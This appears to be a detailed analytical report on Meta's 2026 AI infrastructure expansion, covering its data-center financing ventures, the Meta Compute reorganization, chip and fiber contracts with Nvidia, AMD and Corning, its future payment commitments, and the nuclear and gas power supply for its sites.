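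Meta's announcement of the venture does not address this risk. Before the deal, Entergy had pointed to minimum monthly charges, termination payments and a guarantee from Laidley's parent company, which was then Meta. Miller questioned whether that guarantee still held after Laidley changed owners. A change of ownership does not necessarily cancel a guarantee, so the motion did not prove that customers had lost their protection. The residual value guarantee would not replace that protection, because it pays the venture and its investors rather than Entergy's customers. The commission declined to investigate.

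### El Paso, July 2026

IFR doubted that the Hyperion deal would become a template, since another company's auditor might not accept the same accounting treatment. Meta itself announced another venture with this structure on July 28, 2026, with funds managed by BlackRock, for a campus in El Paso, Texas (Meta, 2026). Meta will be the only tenant at first.

| | Hyperion | El Paso |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Blue Owl funds 80%, Meta 20% | BlackRock funds 80%, Meta 20% |
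| Capacity | 2.064 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt |
| Development cost | about $27 billion | about $14 billion |
| Partner's initial cash | about $7 billion | about $4.9 billion |
| Initial payment to Meta | about $3 billion | about $1 billion |
| Debt | $27.3 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Lease terms | four years, renewable to 20 | four years, renewable to 20 |
| Starting threshold of the guarantee | about $28 billion | about $13 billion |
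| Expected start | 2029 | 2028 |

At both sites, the guarantee starts slightly above the debt and lasts 16 years. The El Paso borrower is Sopaipilla Investor. Its bonds repay principal over time and mature in November 2048, about when a 20-year lease would end, according to Proximo's *BlackRock, Meta prep $12.3bn Texas DC project bond* (2026).

S&P gave the El Paso debt a preliminary A+, as it had at Hyperion, and this time a second agency, Fitch, expected to rate the debt one notch higher at AA-, according to The DESK's *Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre*. Meta did not specify in its announcement how it will account for the El Paso venture. The two guarantees have a combined starting threshold of about $41 billion.

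## January 2026: the announcement, its leaders and the first reactions

At the start of 2026, Meta had two gigawatt-scale clusters under construction, a $600 billion pledge and a joint venture in which outside investors paid for most of the buildings. On January 12, Zuckerberg wrote on Threads, "Today we're establishing a new top-level initiative called Meta Compute." He set a much larger target for this work of "tens of gigawatts this decade" and, in the longer run, hundreds or more. He said the way Meta engineered, invested in and found partners for this infrastructure would become "a strategic advantage".

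The capacities he had given in July 2025 were for individual clusters. Prometheus, at one gigawatt, and Hyperion, at its planned maximum of five, total six gigawatts. To reach even 20 gigawatts, Meta would need the equivalent of almost three more Hyperions. It would have to add four gigawatts a year to get there by the end of 2030 if it started from nothing in 2026.

Zuckerberg included no budget, list of sites or yearly targets in the post. He did not say whether the gigawatt figures included Meta's existing data centers, or whether they referred to IT capacity or total power. He also gave no date for the larger aim of "hundreds of gigawatts."

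In the Reuters article *Meta unveils 'Meta Compute' initiative to build AI infrastructure*, Singh (2026) compared the planned electricity use with that of "small cities or even small countries". Small cities use far less, since twenty gigawatts equals the average demand of about 17 million American homes.

### The leaders and their work

Zuckerberg appointed two people to lead Meta Compute. Santosh Janardhan would "continue to lead" the technical side, which covers system architecture, software, Meta's own chips, tools for its programmers, and the construction and operation of its data centers and network. He had joined the company in 2009 after leading database and storage teams at YouTube, Google and PayPal, according to his official Meta biography, *Santosh Janardhan*. He became head of infrastructure in 2022 and was also co-head of engineering. Quasim (2026) reported in *Meta's Indian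 American infrastructure chief Santosh Janardhan to step down* that he will leave in early 2027.

Daniel Gross would head a new group to plan for the long term, manage relations with suppliers, study the industry and model the business case. Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman (2026) wrote in *Why Meta is positioning itself as an AI infrastructure giant* that the group would work out how much computing Meta would need years ahead, where to build it, how to get scarce chips and energy, and what the business would gain.

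Gross had been at Meta for about six months. In 2024 he had co-founded the AI startup Safe Superintelligence, where he was chief executive, with the former OpenAI researchers Ilya Sutskever and Daniel Levy. Meta reportedly tried to buy the startup, valued at $32 billion, and turned to hiring Gross after Sutskever refused to sell, according to SiliconANGLE's *Safe Superintelligence CEO Daniel Gross joins Meta’s new AI lab* (2025). Although his job was now to plan data centers, The Information had reported during his negotiations with Meta that he would probably work mostly on AI products.

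Gross did have experience buying computing capacity. He and Nat Friedman, who also joined Meta in 2025, ran an investment firm called NFDG. The AI startups it backed could not get enough GPUs, so the firm committed more than $100 million to its own pool, the Andromeda Cluster, which had over 4,000 GPUs by early 2024. Upstarts Media's *The $1.5B Compute Startup Helping AI's Hottest Companies Find GPUs* compares the operation to a 1980s Wall Street trading desk.

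When Andromeda's own capacity sold out, its staff called telecom companies, cryptocurrency miners and computer makers to find more. They leased GPUs in bulk, stocked up when demand dipped, and divided the capacity among startups that needed it only for short bursts. Leasing spared Andromeda the risk that the machines would lose value. Andromeda has since become a separate company, and neither Gross nor Friedman has an active role in it.

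Andromeda was far smaller than what Meta planned. Even at 3.9 kilowatts per GPU, Bernstein's figure for the newest machines, 4,000 GPUs would need about 16 megawatts, less than a thousandth of 20 gigawatts. Gross had shown that he could find and trade scarce capacity, but he had not planned power supplies or construction on anything like Meta's scale.

The same day, Meta named Dina Powell McCormick president and vice chairman. Zuckerberg wrote that she would work on "partnering with governments and sovereigns" to build and finance the infrastructure. In finance, a sovereign is a national government or an investment fund that it owns. Powell McCormick led the business that served such clients during her 16 years at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, according to Meta (2026). She came to Meta from BDT & MSD Partners, a merchant bank.

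She had also served as an assistant secretary of state under President George W. Bush and a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Axios' *Meta taps Dina Powell McCormick as president and vice chairman* (2026) noted that her husband, David McCormick, is a Republican senator from Pennsylvania. Trump praised the appointment. TheWrap's *Meta Sets Former Trump Advisor Dina Powell McCormick as President* reports that she sat on Meta's board from April to December 2025, so she was a director when Meta announced the Hyperion venture and the $600 billion pledge.

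Meta gave her a wider job than Zuckerberg described in his post. She would help guide the whole company's strategy and make sure that the infrastructure investments met their goals and benefited the communities around the sites. She would also look for new "strategic capital partnerships". Meta did not explain in the announcement how this would fit with the work of Susan Li, the chief financial officer.

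### What was new

Meta had started work on Hyperion a year earlier, so some observers wondered why it needed a new organization. "This was kind of a head scratcher," Patrick Moorhead, chief analyst at Moor Insights and Strategy, told Goldman. Li had already told investors in the summer of 2025 that leading AI infrastructure would be "a core advantage" in developing the best models and products, according to TechCrunch's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is launching its own AI infrastructure initiative*.

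The technical work changed least. SiliconANGLE reported that Meta Compute would centralize control of software, chips, networks and data centers, but Zuckerberg said Janardhan would "continue" his duties, which suggests that one person already oversaw most of these areas. The clearest change for Janardhan was that he, like Gross, now reported directly to Zuckerberg, according to Mann's organization chart for The Information.

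Gross's group was new, and it separated long-range planning from daily operations, so planners could think about 2029 while Janardhan's staff dealt with this year's construction delays. One drawback was that a decision about how many GPUs to buy from Nvidia depended on both leaders, because Janardhan was in charge of designing Meta's own chips while Gross managed relations with suppliers. SiliconANGLE suggested that the new organization might improve accountability for the spending, but that is doubtful. If a building stood half empty, Janardhan could blame Gross's forecast and Gross could blame Janardhan's schedule, and only Zuckerberg was above both.

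Gross hinted at the group's purpose when he advertised for staff on X. He wanted people with backgrounds in deep learning (the technique behind modern AI) and semiconductors, but also in supply chains, commodities, energy, "sovereigns", Excel and prediction markets, where people bet on future events. He added "monitoring situations", apparently as a joke. Upstarts Media reports that he also posted in January about building a "compute desk" for Meta, which sounds similar to Andromeda.

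A commodity trader or an investment bank would look for many of these skills. Goldman inferred that Meta was preparing to hedge against changes in the cost of power and hardware. A hedge is a deal that limits the damage from a price change, such as a ten-year contract for electricity at a fixed price. Meta had good reason to want this protection, since a 10% rise in the price of server racks would add $2.7 billion to the cost of Bernstein's one-gigawatt site.

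The group also faced uncertainty about how much computing Meta would need. On January 28, in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), Li spoke of "a very wide range of possible capacity demand over the years to come". She said Meta was keeping its options open by changing how it developed sites, renting cloud capacity and using new forms of ownership. Choosing among these options requires people who can compare their prices, and the hiring list fits that work well. The list is evidence of what Gross intended, but it does not show that Meta later made any hedges.

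On the same call, Zuckerberg was more specific about the "strategic advantage" he had mentioned in the post. He wanted Meta to build AI infrastructure more efficiently than any other company. Meta Compute would make long-term investments in chips and energy, and he expected the cost per gigawatt "to decrease significantly over time". At Bernstein's October 2026 price of $39.5 billion per gigawatt, a 10% reduction would save about $79 billion over 20 gigawatts.

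Such a saving gives Meta an advantage only if its rivals cannot get the same prices. A fall in the market price of memory, for example, helps every buyer. Meta's own chip designs and favorable long-term contracts are harder to copy. Cost per gigawatt also doesn't measure how much computing each gigawatt supports.

### How analysts interpreted the launch

Moorhead concluded that Zuckerberg had written mainly for investors and employees, to show that Meta still belonged among the leading builders of AI infrastructure. Rick Pederson of Bow River Capital, an investment firm, agreed and told Goldman that analysts increasingly saw Meta as trying to catch up with Google and OpenAI. He supposed that other hyperscalers had similar organizations, but said Zuckerberg "took the opportunity to define it".

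The timing supports them. Llama 4 had disappointed, Meta had not yet released the models from its new labs, and its quarterly results were due in about two weeks. Their explanation accounts well for why Meta publicly announced what was partly an internal reorganization, but it is less clear on why Meta created a new planning group and changed reporting lines. Meta could have presented those changes to investors without making them.

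Lane Dilg, a former head of infrastructure policy at OpenAI, thought the change was more fundamental. In her view, Meta was "doubling down on infrastructure as an investment portfolio rather than simply a cost center". A cost center is a part of a company that spends money to support other parts. If Meta treats its data centers as a portfolio, it must judge each by what it earns and decide which to own, which to share with partners and when to leave them. Dilg thought Gross was a sensible choice for this because of his work with AI startups and Andromeda.

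The Hyperion venture fits her description, since Meta kept a 20% stake and the right to leave after four years, and so does Gross's hiring list. But investors in buildings or power plants usually earn rent or sell electricity, while Meta still used its computing capacity for its own products in January 2026. The investor Michael Burry, known for his bet against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, expected Meta's return on capital to "crash".

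Umesh Padval, an investor and company director, said hyperscalers were now investing in power projects with both cash and debt, and that Powell McCormick could help Meta finance its sites and get approvals faster. The financing part of his explanation has the most direct support, because Meta had publicly given her the task of finding capital.

Her value in obtaining approvals is less certain. Her government experience was in Washington, while local authorities and state regulators make many of the decisions that affect a data center. Louisiana's Public Service Commission, for example, approved the power plants for Hyperion. Meta had also secured large amounts of power before the reorganization. By the time of the launch, it had 20-year agreements to buy electricity from three nuclear plants, according to Singh.

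Axios' *Meta launches new "Meta Compute" initiative to build AI infrastructure* suggested that a formal organization could help Meta handle political and economic scrutiny as opposition to data centers grew and towns asked whether the jobs were worth the effects on water and electricity. Powell McCormick's responsibility for local economic benefits is some evidence for this, although Zuckerberg did not mention communities in the launch post.

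These explanations are compatible, and each fits a different part of the announcement. Padval's and Dilg's are better supported than the idea that the announcement was only a signal, because Meta assigned senior people to finance and planning.

### "Personal superintelligence"

Zuckerberg wrote that Meta Compute would help "deliver personal superintelligence to billions of people around the world". He had set out the idea in Meta's letter *Personal Superintelligence* on July 30, 2025. He imagined an AI that knows its users deeply, understands their goals and helps achieve them, from creating things to being a better friend. He also predicted that glasses that see what their wearers see and hear what they hear would become people's main computers.

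He wrote that, by contrast, unnamed others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally toward automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live "on a dole of its output". He said Meta would instead let individuals decide how to use it.

Singh's Reuters report described personal superintelligence as a theoretical point at which machines outthink humans, which is closer to the usual meaning of "superintelligence" alone. By "personal", Zuckerberg meant that each user would direct the AI toward their own goals. He did not specify how capable the AI must be, so Meta could apply the phrase to anything from a very good assistant to a machine that surpasses every human expert.

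His examples on the January call were mostly modest. He described social media feeds that adapt to personal goals, shopping tools that find suitable products, and an assistant that knows a user's history, interests and relationships. In *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*, Goldman (2025) had already noted the contrast between such uses and the money involved. Her headline asked why his pitch felt "so underwhelming".

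Even a modest assistant could need a lot of computing capacity if billions of people used it. More than 3.5 billion people use at least one of Meta's apps every day. If each of them asked an AI ten questions a day, each answer took about 100 trillion calculations, and each GPU managed a quadrillion useful calculations a second, Meta would need about 40,000 GPUs. At 3.9 kilowatts each, they would draw about 0.16 gigawatts, though Meta would need more capacity for busy hours.

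On these assumptions, ordinary chat therefore cannot justify tens of gigawatts. But an AI that worked for its user all day might do a hundred times as much computing, and serving everyone would then take about 4 million GPUs and 16 gigawatts. Training new models would take more capacity. The case for building on this scale depends heavily on whether people want such agents and whether Meta can supply them at a price users or advertisers will pay.

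Meta could, in principle, offer such a service with another company's model. An analyst on the call asked Zuckerberg whether Meta needed a leading general model of its own. He replied that the most advanced AI might not always be available to everyone through an API, which lets one company's software use another's, partly because of competition and partly because of safety. Meta therefore had to control the technology if it wanted to design its own products, he said. This is a reason for Meta to train its own models, but not necessarily to own the data centers, since it can train and run its models on rented computers.

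Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked which sources of revenue would justify the investment over the next three to ten years. Zuckerberg warned that his answers might be "somewhat unfulfilling" because Meta was still rebuilding its AI work. He named better recommendations and advertising, subscriptions, shopping, and tools for businesses, but gave no figures. Later in the call he said advertising would remain by far the most important source of growth for the next couple of years.

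Meta was also short of computing capacity for its existing business. Li said demand inside the company had grown faster than supply during 2025. Meta would add rented cloud capacity in 2026, but she expected shortages through much of the year, until more of its own data centers opened.

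## 2026: contracts for chips and rented computing capacity

Outside investors are paying for most of the buildings at Hyperion, but Meta has to supply the computers. Within about six weeks of launching Meta Compute, Meta had large agreements with the glassmaker Corning for optical fiber and with Nvidia and AMD for processors.

### Fiber from Corning, GPUs from Nvidia

On January 27, Corning (2026) announced that it would supply Meta's US data centers with up to $6 billion of optical fiber, cable and connecting equipment over several years. Optical fiber carries data as pulses of light, and a cluster needs a great deal of it because thousands of racks must constantly exchange results during training. According to Ramesh, Corning could earn the full amount by the end of the decade, which would average about $1.2 billion a year.

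The $6 billion is a ceiling, so Meta may buy less. Even the full amount is less than a quarter of what Bernstein estimates the server racks for a single one-gigawatt site cost. But GPUs are useless for training without network links, so Meta has good reason to secure its fiber early.

The Nvidia agreement followed on February 17. It covers "millions" of GPUs from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, and its successor, Rubin. Meta will also deploy Nvidia's network switches and its Grace CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work alongside GPUs. It may also deploy a newer CPU, Vera, which the companies said has "potential for large-scale deployment in 2027", according to TechInformed. Nvidia systems already run in the Prometheus cluster in Ohio.

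The companies did not disclose the deal's value. SiliconANGLE's *Meta agrees to buy millions more AI chips from Nvidia* (2026) suggested it was worth billions of dollars, which is almost certainly far too low. "Millions" must mean at least two million GPUs, which would fill about 27,800 racks of 72 GPUs each. Parameter reported that HSBC put the price of a Blackwell rack at about $3 million and expected Rubin hardware to cost about 40% more. At those prices, two million GPUs would cost about $83 billion if they were all Blackwell and $117 billion if they were all Rubin.

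Two million Rubin GPUs would also need about 7.8 gigawatts of site power at Bernstein's ratio. At Bernstein's October price of $7.52 million a rack, they would cost $209 billion. The two cost estimates come from different analysts and may include different equipment, but the gap shows how much the total depends on the prices Meta negotiated in February, which outsiders don't know.

### Six gigawatts from AMD

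AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, announced its agreement a week later, on February 24. According to AMD (2026), Meta will deploy up to six gigawatts of AMD's Instinct GPUs over several generations. The first gigawatt uses a custom GPU based on AMD's MI450 design and adapted to Meta's workloads. AMD planned to start shipping this GPU in the second half of 2026, in a rack called Helios that the two companies developed together.

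AMD called the agreement "definitive" but announced no minimum purchase and no dates for the other five gigawatts, so the total could be much less than the "up to" six gigawatts. AMD's management told investors to expect "significant double-digit billions of dollars per gigawatt", according to MarketBeat. The market commentary *Story Stocks* cited an estimate of $60 billion to $100 billion over five years, and Fortune (2026) reported that the total could exceed $100 billion. At the $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt that chip suppliers hope to earn, six gigawatts would bring in $90 billion to $120 billion.

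AMD also gave Meta a warrant, the right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price. Meta can buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, for one cent each, a price reported by Fortune (2026). Buying all of them would cost $1.6 million.

Meta earns the shares in portions called tranches. The first tranche vests, meaning Meta earns the right to it, when AMD has shipped one gigawatt of GPUs. The rest vest as purchases grow to six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach set levels, which rise to $600 for the last tranche, according to the regulatory filing that Boardroom Alpha reproduced. To claim a vested tranche, Meta must also meet certain technical and commercial conditions, and its right to claim expires on February 23, 2031.

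Suppose the warrant has six equal tranches and AMD's shares trade at $300 when Meta earns the first. Meta would get about 26.7 million shares, worth $8 billion. If it paid AMD $17.5 billion for the first gigawatt, the shares would be worth about 46% of that price. If Meta later earns every tranche and AMD's stock trades at $600, all six tranches of shares would be worth $96 billion, close to the $105 billion that six gigawatts would cost at the same price per gigawatt. But if AMD's shares stay below the required levels, Meta gets no discount from the warrant, however many GPUs it buys.

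### Why a chipmaker would pay its customer in shares

Nvidia took an early lead in GPUs for training, and AI developers wrote much of their software for its chips. A customer that switches to AMD must adapt that software, so AMD has to offer an incentive. Cutting prices would have immediately reduced AMD's cash income, and other customers would have asked for the same discount.

The warrant costs AMD no cash, and its value depends on two things AMD wants: Meta buying several gigawatts of chips and AMD's share price rising. It also gives Meta's engineers a reason to make the chips work well, because a successful deployment would help AMD win other customers and raise the value of Meta's AMD shares. Jean Hu, AMD's chief financial officer, said the warrant was meant to align the two companies' incentives, according to MarketBeat.

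AMD's other shareholders bear the cost, because their part of the company falls to about 91% if Meta claims all 160 million shares. *Story Stocks* listed this dilution and pressure on AMD's profit margins among investors' concerns. US accounting rules also generally require a company to deduct the value of shares it gives a customer from the revenue it earns from that customer. According to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), the effect of such warrants was a main topic of AMD's call with analysts in November 2026.

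AMD's shares nevertheless rose almost 9% on the day of the agreement. That makes sense if investors expected AMD to sell far fewer GPUs without it. The price conditions also protect investors, because they give up the last tranche only if AMD's shares have reached $600.

AMD had begun deliveries by November. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, named Meta among the customers that had quickly brought their first Helios racks into operation. These racks may be only a small part of the first gigawatt. Meta would have to buy an average of about 1.3 gigawatts a year from the middle of 2026 to earn the whole warrant before it expires. That is more than 40% of the roughly 3 gigawatts that AMD and its customers plan to deploy in 2027. Purchases by Meta's affiliates and "Authorized Purchasers" also count toward the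 six gigawatts, so Meta may be able to include chips that a cloud company buys on its behalf.

### Meta's own chips

The Nvidia order is weak evidence of trouble with MTIA, the chips Meta designed for inference, because Meta also needs GPUs for training. SiliconANGLE, however, thought the order raised doubts about MTIA. AMD's chips compete with MTIA more directly. Zuckerberg said the AMD agreement would help Meta deploy "efficient inference compute".

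Meta could still use both in-house chips and GPUs. Designing a chip costs about the same whether a company makes ten thousand or a million of them, but each one Meta makes saves it the profit that Nvidia or AMD would have earned. An in-house chip is therefore most attractive for very large tasks that change slowly, such as ranking posts and ads. GPUs are safer for new kinds of models, since an in-house chip takes years to design and the models may have changed by then. AMD's custom GPU is a compromise, since AMD does most of the design but adapts the chip to Meta's needs.

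Cheaper chips may save less than they seem to. Google's cheaper TPU racks, for example, barely reduce Bernstein's estimate of the cost of a one-gigawatt site. MTIA will make Meta's gigawatts more valuable only if it does more useful work with the same electricity or substantially reduces the cost of equipping a site.

### What Meta gains from several suppliers

The warrant is the best evidence that competition gets Meta better terms, because a supplier with no serious rival would be unlikely to offer a customer a tenth of its shares. Nvidia also had reason to worry about losing business. According to Parameter, fears that Meta would switch to Google's TPUs had held down Nvidia's share price for months, and the February agreement eased them. Investors evidently thought Meta had a real alternative, but that doesn't show that Nvidia lowered its prices.

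Having several suppliers did not protect Meta from a general rise in costs. In April 2026, Meta raised its forecast of capital expenditure for the year by $10 billion, to between $125 billion and $145 billion, mainly because it expected to pay more for components (Meta, 2026). Nvidia and AMD both rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make their most advanced chips and buy memory from the same few companies. When those suppliers run short, a customer that switches from Nvidia to AMD still faces the same shortage.

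With AMD as a second supplier, Meta can keep building if a new Nvidia product is late or if Nvidia sends more of its chips to other customers. But a memory shortage or a long stoppage at TSMC would affect both suppliers, and probably MTIA too. Su said AMD was still working with its own suppliers to get enough wafers, packaging and memory.

The main difficulty in using several kinds of chips is software. Nvidia's GPUs use its CUDA software and AMD's use ROCm. Engineers can write much of an AI model in code that runs on either, but they must adapt the parts that determine its speed to each kind of chip. They then have to check that the model still gives correct results and find the faults that appear only when thousands of chips work together. They must do the same work for MTIA, Meta's own chip.

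Neither company has published what this work costs Meta, but a rough calculation suggests the scale. If Meta employed 1,000 engineers to support AMD's chips, at $1 million each, it would spend $1 billion a year. Using Bernstein's figures, a 5% saving on the racks for one gigawatt is worth about $1.3 billion. On these assumptions, Meta would recover the cost of adding a second supplier once it installed about a gigawatt of that supplier's chips a year, but a small company could never recover it.

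The calculation leaves out delays, which may matter more to Meta than engineers' salaries. If researchers have to wait three months for working software, expensive machines lose part of their short useful life. Different chips are also hard to combine in one training job, so spare AMD GPUs may not help a team that has run out of Nvidia ones. Su's statement that customers were running their latest models on Helios with "very strong performance" is encouraging for Meta, but AMD sells Helios and has an interest in promoting it.

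Meta has also become dependent on Nvidia for more types of hardware, because it agreed to buy the company's CPUs and switches as well as its GPUs. Shares in Arista Networks, which makes competing switches, fell 3.2% after the announcement, according to Parameter. But Meta kept an alternative in AMD, which a week later named it a lead customer for its next two generations of CPUs.

### Why Meta rents capacity as well

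In October 2025, Meta (2025) told investors that its computing needs had grown considerably even since the previous quarter. It planned to meet them "both by building our own infrastructure and contracting with third party cloud providers". Its providers include Google and smaller companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, that mainly rent out GPUs.

The simplest reason to rent is speed. A large data center takes years to build, and Meta's leases at Hyperion don't begin until 2029. A cloud company may already have a powered building and chips on order. Renting can also suit a temporary need, such as the period before a new site opens, because Meta doesn't have to own the machines for as long as they last.

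Renting capacity also changes where the cost appears in Meta's accounts. Meta records the cost of building a site as capital expenditure, and cloud fees as an operating expense in the year it uses the service. In its 2026 forecast, Meta therefore included third-party cloud spending among the infrastructure costs behind most of its expense growth, and forecast capital expenditure separately.

The table compares owning one gigawatt of capacity with renting it. The first column uses Bernstein's figure of $39.5 billion for a site, written off over six years, plus $1.3 billion a year for electricity. The second assumes rent of $10 billion a year, somewhat above Epoch AI's estimate of what a gigawatt of IT capacity costs its owner.

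| | Build | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure in the first year | $39.5 billion | none |
| Expense each year | $7.9 billion | $10 billion |
| Cash spent in the first year | $40.8 billion | $10 billion |
| Cash spent over five years | $46 billion | $50 billion |

In this example, renting reduces Meta's reported profit by $2.1 billion a year more than owning would, but leaves it with about $31 billion more cash at the end of the first year. By the end of the fifth year, Meta has spent $4 billion more by renting and owns neither the building nor the used servers. The rented gigawatt does not appear in Meta's capital expenditure, so investors who track only that figure would miss it.

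If a rental contract gives Meta control of particular machines or buildings, accountants may treat it as a lease, and part of the payments on a finance lease counts as capital expenditure. Meta also rents space in other companies' data centers for its own servers, an arrangement called colocation, but it still has to buy the chips.

Under one cloud contract, Meta might have to buy up to $14.72 billion of capacity over five years, minus any capacity the provider sells to other customers, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to Meta's first-quarter accounts. If the provider sold $10 billion of it elsewhere, for example, Meta would owe at most $4.72 billion.

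This promise makes it easier for the provider to borrow and build, and it gives Meta a claim on capacity it may need. But Meta would have to pay most when demand for AI computing was weak, and it might then have too many machines of its own. The residual value guarantee at Hyperion carries the same kind of risk. Zuckerberg hinted in July 2026 that Meta could start a cloud business (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta stock drops 10% as free cash flow gets crushed*), so it might try to resell the surplus, but it would be selling into the same weak market.

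### $825 billion of future payments

By the autumn, Meta had committed to about $825 billion of future payments, according to 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026), a report on Meta's third-quarter filing. The total included $355.7 billion for leases that had not started, $454.5 billion for contracts that Meta could not cancel, and the contingent cloud purchase, which was still about $14.7 billion.

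The leases and contracts had both almost doubled in six months:

| | March 31, 2026 | June 30, 2026 | September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet started | $182.9 billion | about $279 billion | $355.7 billion |
| Non-cancelable contracts | $237.7 billion | $349.3 billion | $454.5 billion |
| Part of the contracts due in 2027 | $47.7 billion | $81.7 billion | $121.4 billion |

The June figures come from Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet*. They don't include another $68 billion of data center leases that Meta signed in July, which is why news reports that month put its commitments at almost $700 billion.

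The contracts cover cloud services, servers, network equipment, data centers and electricity. They also cover the manufacture of headsets and smart glasses, but Rijo (2026), in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*, attributes most of the total to AI infrastructure. In its note for the first quarter, Meta named none of the cloud companies and gave no separate total for cloud services, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of its computing capacity Meta will rent.

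Meta could end up paying more than $825 billion. Some contracts have variable prices or quantities, and Meta discloses only the minimum it is sure to owe, according to 凤凰网's *Meta开启AI超级投入，未来支出承诺逼近7000亿美元* (2026). That minimum would exclude the rent for optional renewals at Hyperion and any of AMD's six gigawatts that Meta has not firmly ordered.

The commitments total about ten times Meta's long-term debt of $80.9 billion, but Meta has already received the money it borrowed and has yet to receive most of the chips, buildings and services it has committed to pay for. Some of the leases last up to 30 years. Adding the commitments to Meta's forecasts of capital expenditure would count payments for servers twice.

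Suppliers want firm commitments because they must spend money long before Meta pays them. Under one multiyear purchase agreement, Meta set aside $5 billion in cash that it cannot use for anything else until it has met its obligations. The note doesn't identify the supplier. In April, Meta signed more infrastructure contracts, which added about $24 billion to its commitments.

Such contracts weaken Zuckerberg's argument that Meta could slow down if it built too early, and Li's argument that renting capacity helps keep Meta's options open. Meta must pay $121.4 billion in 2027 under contracts it cannot cancel, about 1.7 times its entire capital expenditure in 2025. BTW Media warned that long commitments also make Meta dependent on developers, landlords, utilities and cloud companies. Meta can still decline to renew a lease or to buy the optional part of AMD's six gigawatts, but this would do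 little to reduce what it owes in 2027.

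## 2026: electricity supply and the effects on host communities

A one-gigawatt data center uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. Meta has long-term electricity contracts, and in January 2026 it announced three nuclear agreements. In Louisiana, the local utility is building gas plants to serve the Hyperion campus.

### Nuclear power: running plants and planned reactors

On January 9, three days before Zuckerberg announced Meta Compute, Meta announced agreements with Vistra, a power company, and with TerraPower and Oklo, which develop new kinds of reactors. According to World Nuclear News' *Meta announces 'landmark' agreements for new nuclear*, Meta said they would support up to 6.6 gigawatts of capacity by 2035. That total combines plants that have run for decades with reactors that nobody has built:

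| Source | Capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Vistra's Perry and Davis-Besse plants, Ohio | 2,176 megawatts | running |
| Extra output from those plants and Beaver Valley, Pennsylvania | 433 megawatts | upgrades to running plants |
| Oklo's planned campus in Pike County, Ohio | up to 1,200 megawatts | not yet built, possibly from 2030 |
| TerraPower's planned reactors | up to 2,800 megawatts | not yet built, first units as early as 2032 |

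The Vistra figures come from Nuclear Newswire's *The Meta-Vistra deal* (2026). About 60% of the 6.6 gigawatts depends on the planned reactors, and a third comes from plants that were already supplying the grid.

Meta will buy Vistra's power under 20-year contracts, but the electricity still flows into PJM, the shared grid that covers Ohio, Pennsylvania and several other states. If a new cluster draws another gigawatt from PJM, power plants must produce another gigawatt, whatever contracts Meta holds. Of the power Vistra is selling, only the 433 megawatts from upgrades is new.

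Meta (2026) said the agreements would "extend and expand" the operation of the three existing plants. That is a good argument for a plant that would otherwise close, since 20 years of assured income helps its owner pay for repairs. But data centers are raising demand, and Vistra could probably have found other buyers, which weakens the argument.

Meta will help fund eight plants that use TerraPower's Natrium design, which combines a sodium-cooled reactor with energy storage. Each plant would produce about 350 megawatts continuously. According to TerraPower (2026), the storage could raise the combined output from 2.8 to 4 gigawatts, but only for limited periods, because it releases energy the reactors produced earlier.

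Oklo's reactors are much smaller. Nuclear Newswire's *Meta’s new nuclear deals with Oklo and TerraPower* (2026) reports that Meta could support up to sixteen, which works out at 75 megawatts each. W.Media's *Meta unveils new nuclear power partnerships for data centers and AI infrastructure* (2026) gives 2030 as the earliest date for the Ohio campus. Even if both developers keep to their schedules, Meta will get no power from these reactors during its gigawatt sites' first years.

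### Ten gas plants for Hyperion

Entergy Louisiana, a utility with 1.1 million customers, chose gas to power Hyperion. Its new plants are combined-cycle units, which burn gas in one turbine and use the hot exhaust to make steam for another. The state's Public Service Commission approved three of them, with a total capacity of 2,262 megawatts, on August 20, 2025. Two are in Richland Parish, near the campus, and should start in late 2028. Entergy expects the third, in St. Charles Parish near New Orleans, to follow by the end of 2029.

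On March 27, 2026, Entergy and Meta announced an agreement for seven more gas plants with a combined capacity of over 5,200 megawatts. Entergy also plans about 240 miles of high-voltage lines, batteries at three locations and upgrades to nuclear plants. The ten gas plants would add more than 30% to Louisiana's generating capacity and cost nearly $11 billion, according to *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus* (Blum, 2026).

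Meta had not yet committed to the larger campus. Rachel Peterson, its vice president for data centers, called Entergy's application "one of several factors needed" for an expansion. Meta committed in July, raising its planned investment to more than $50 billion and the campus's IT capacity to 5 gigawatts. The buildings will cover nearly 10 million square feet, according to Louisiana Economic Development, compared with 4 million in the original plan. Hawkins (2026), in *Meta is investing $40B more to expand Richland Parish data center project*, reported that Governor Jeff Landry presented the expansion as proof that his economic strategy worked.

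The ten plants would provide about 7.5 gigawatts, slightly more than the enlarged campus would need at peak. If its computers use 5 gigawatts, the whole site would need 6.5 to 7 gigawatts, based on Epoch AI's overhead factors of 1.3 to 1.4. Without the seven additional plants, Entergy would need another source for most of the campus's power.

### What the regulators approved in 2025

The commission voted four to one to approve the first three plants as part of a settlement between Entergy, the commission's staff, Walmart, the Sierra Club and a renewable energy association. Commissioner Davante Lewis voted against it. Commissioner Foster Campbell, who proposed the approval, described the project as a chance to bring jobs to one of the state's poorest regions. He also praised the settlement's "numerous protective conditions to mitigate the risk" to other customers, according to the Louisiana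 Public Service Commission's *Minutes from August 20, 2025 Open Session* (2025).

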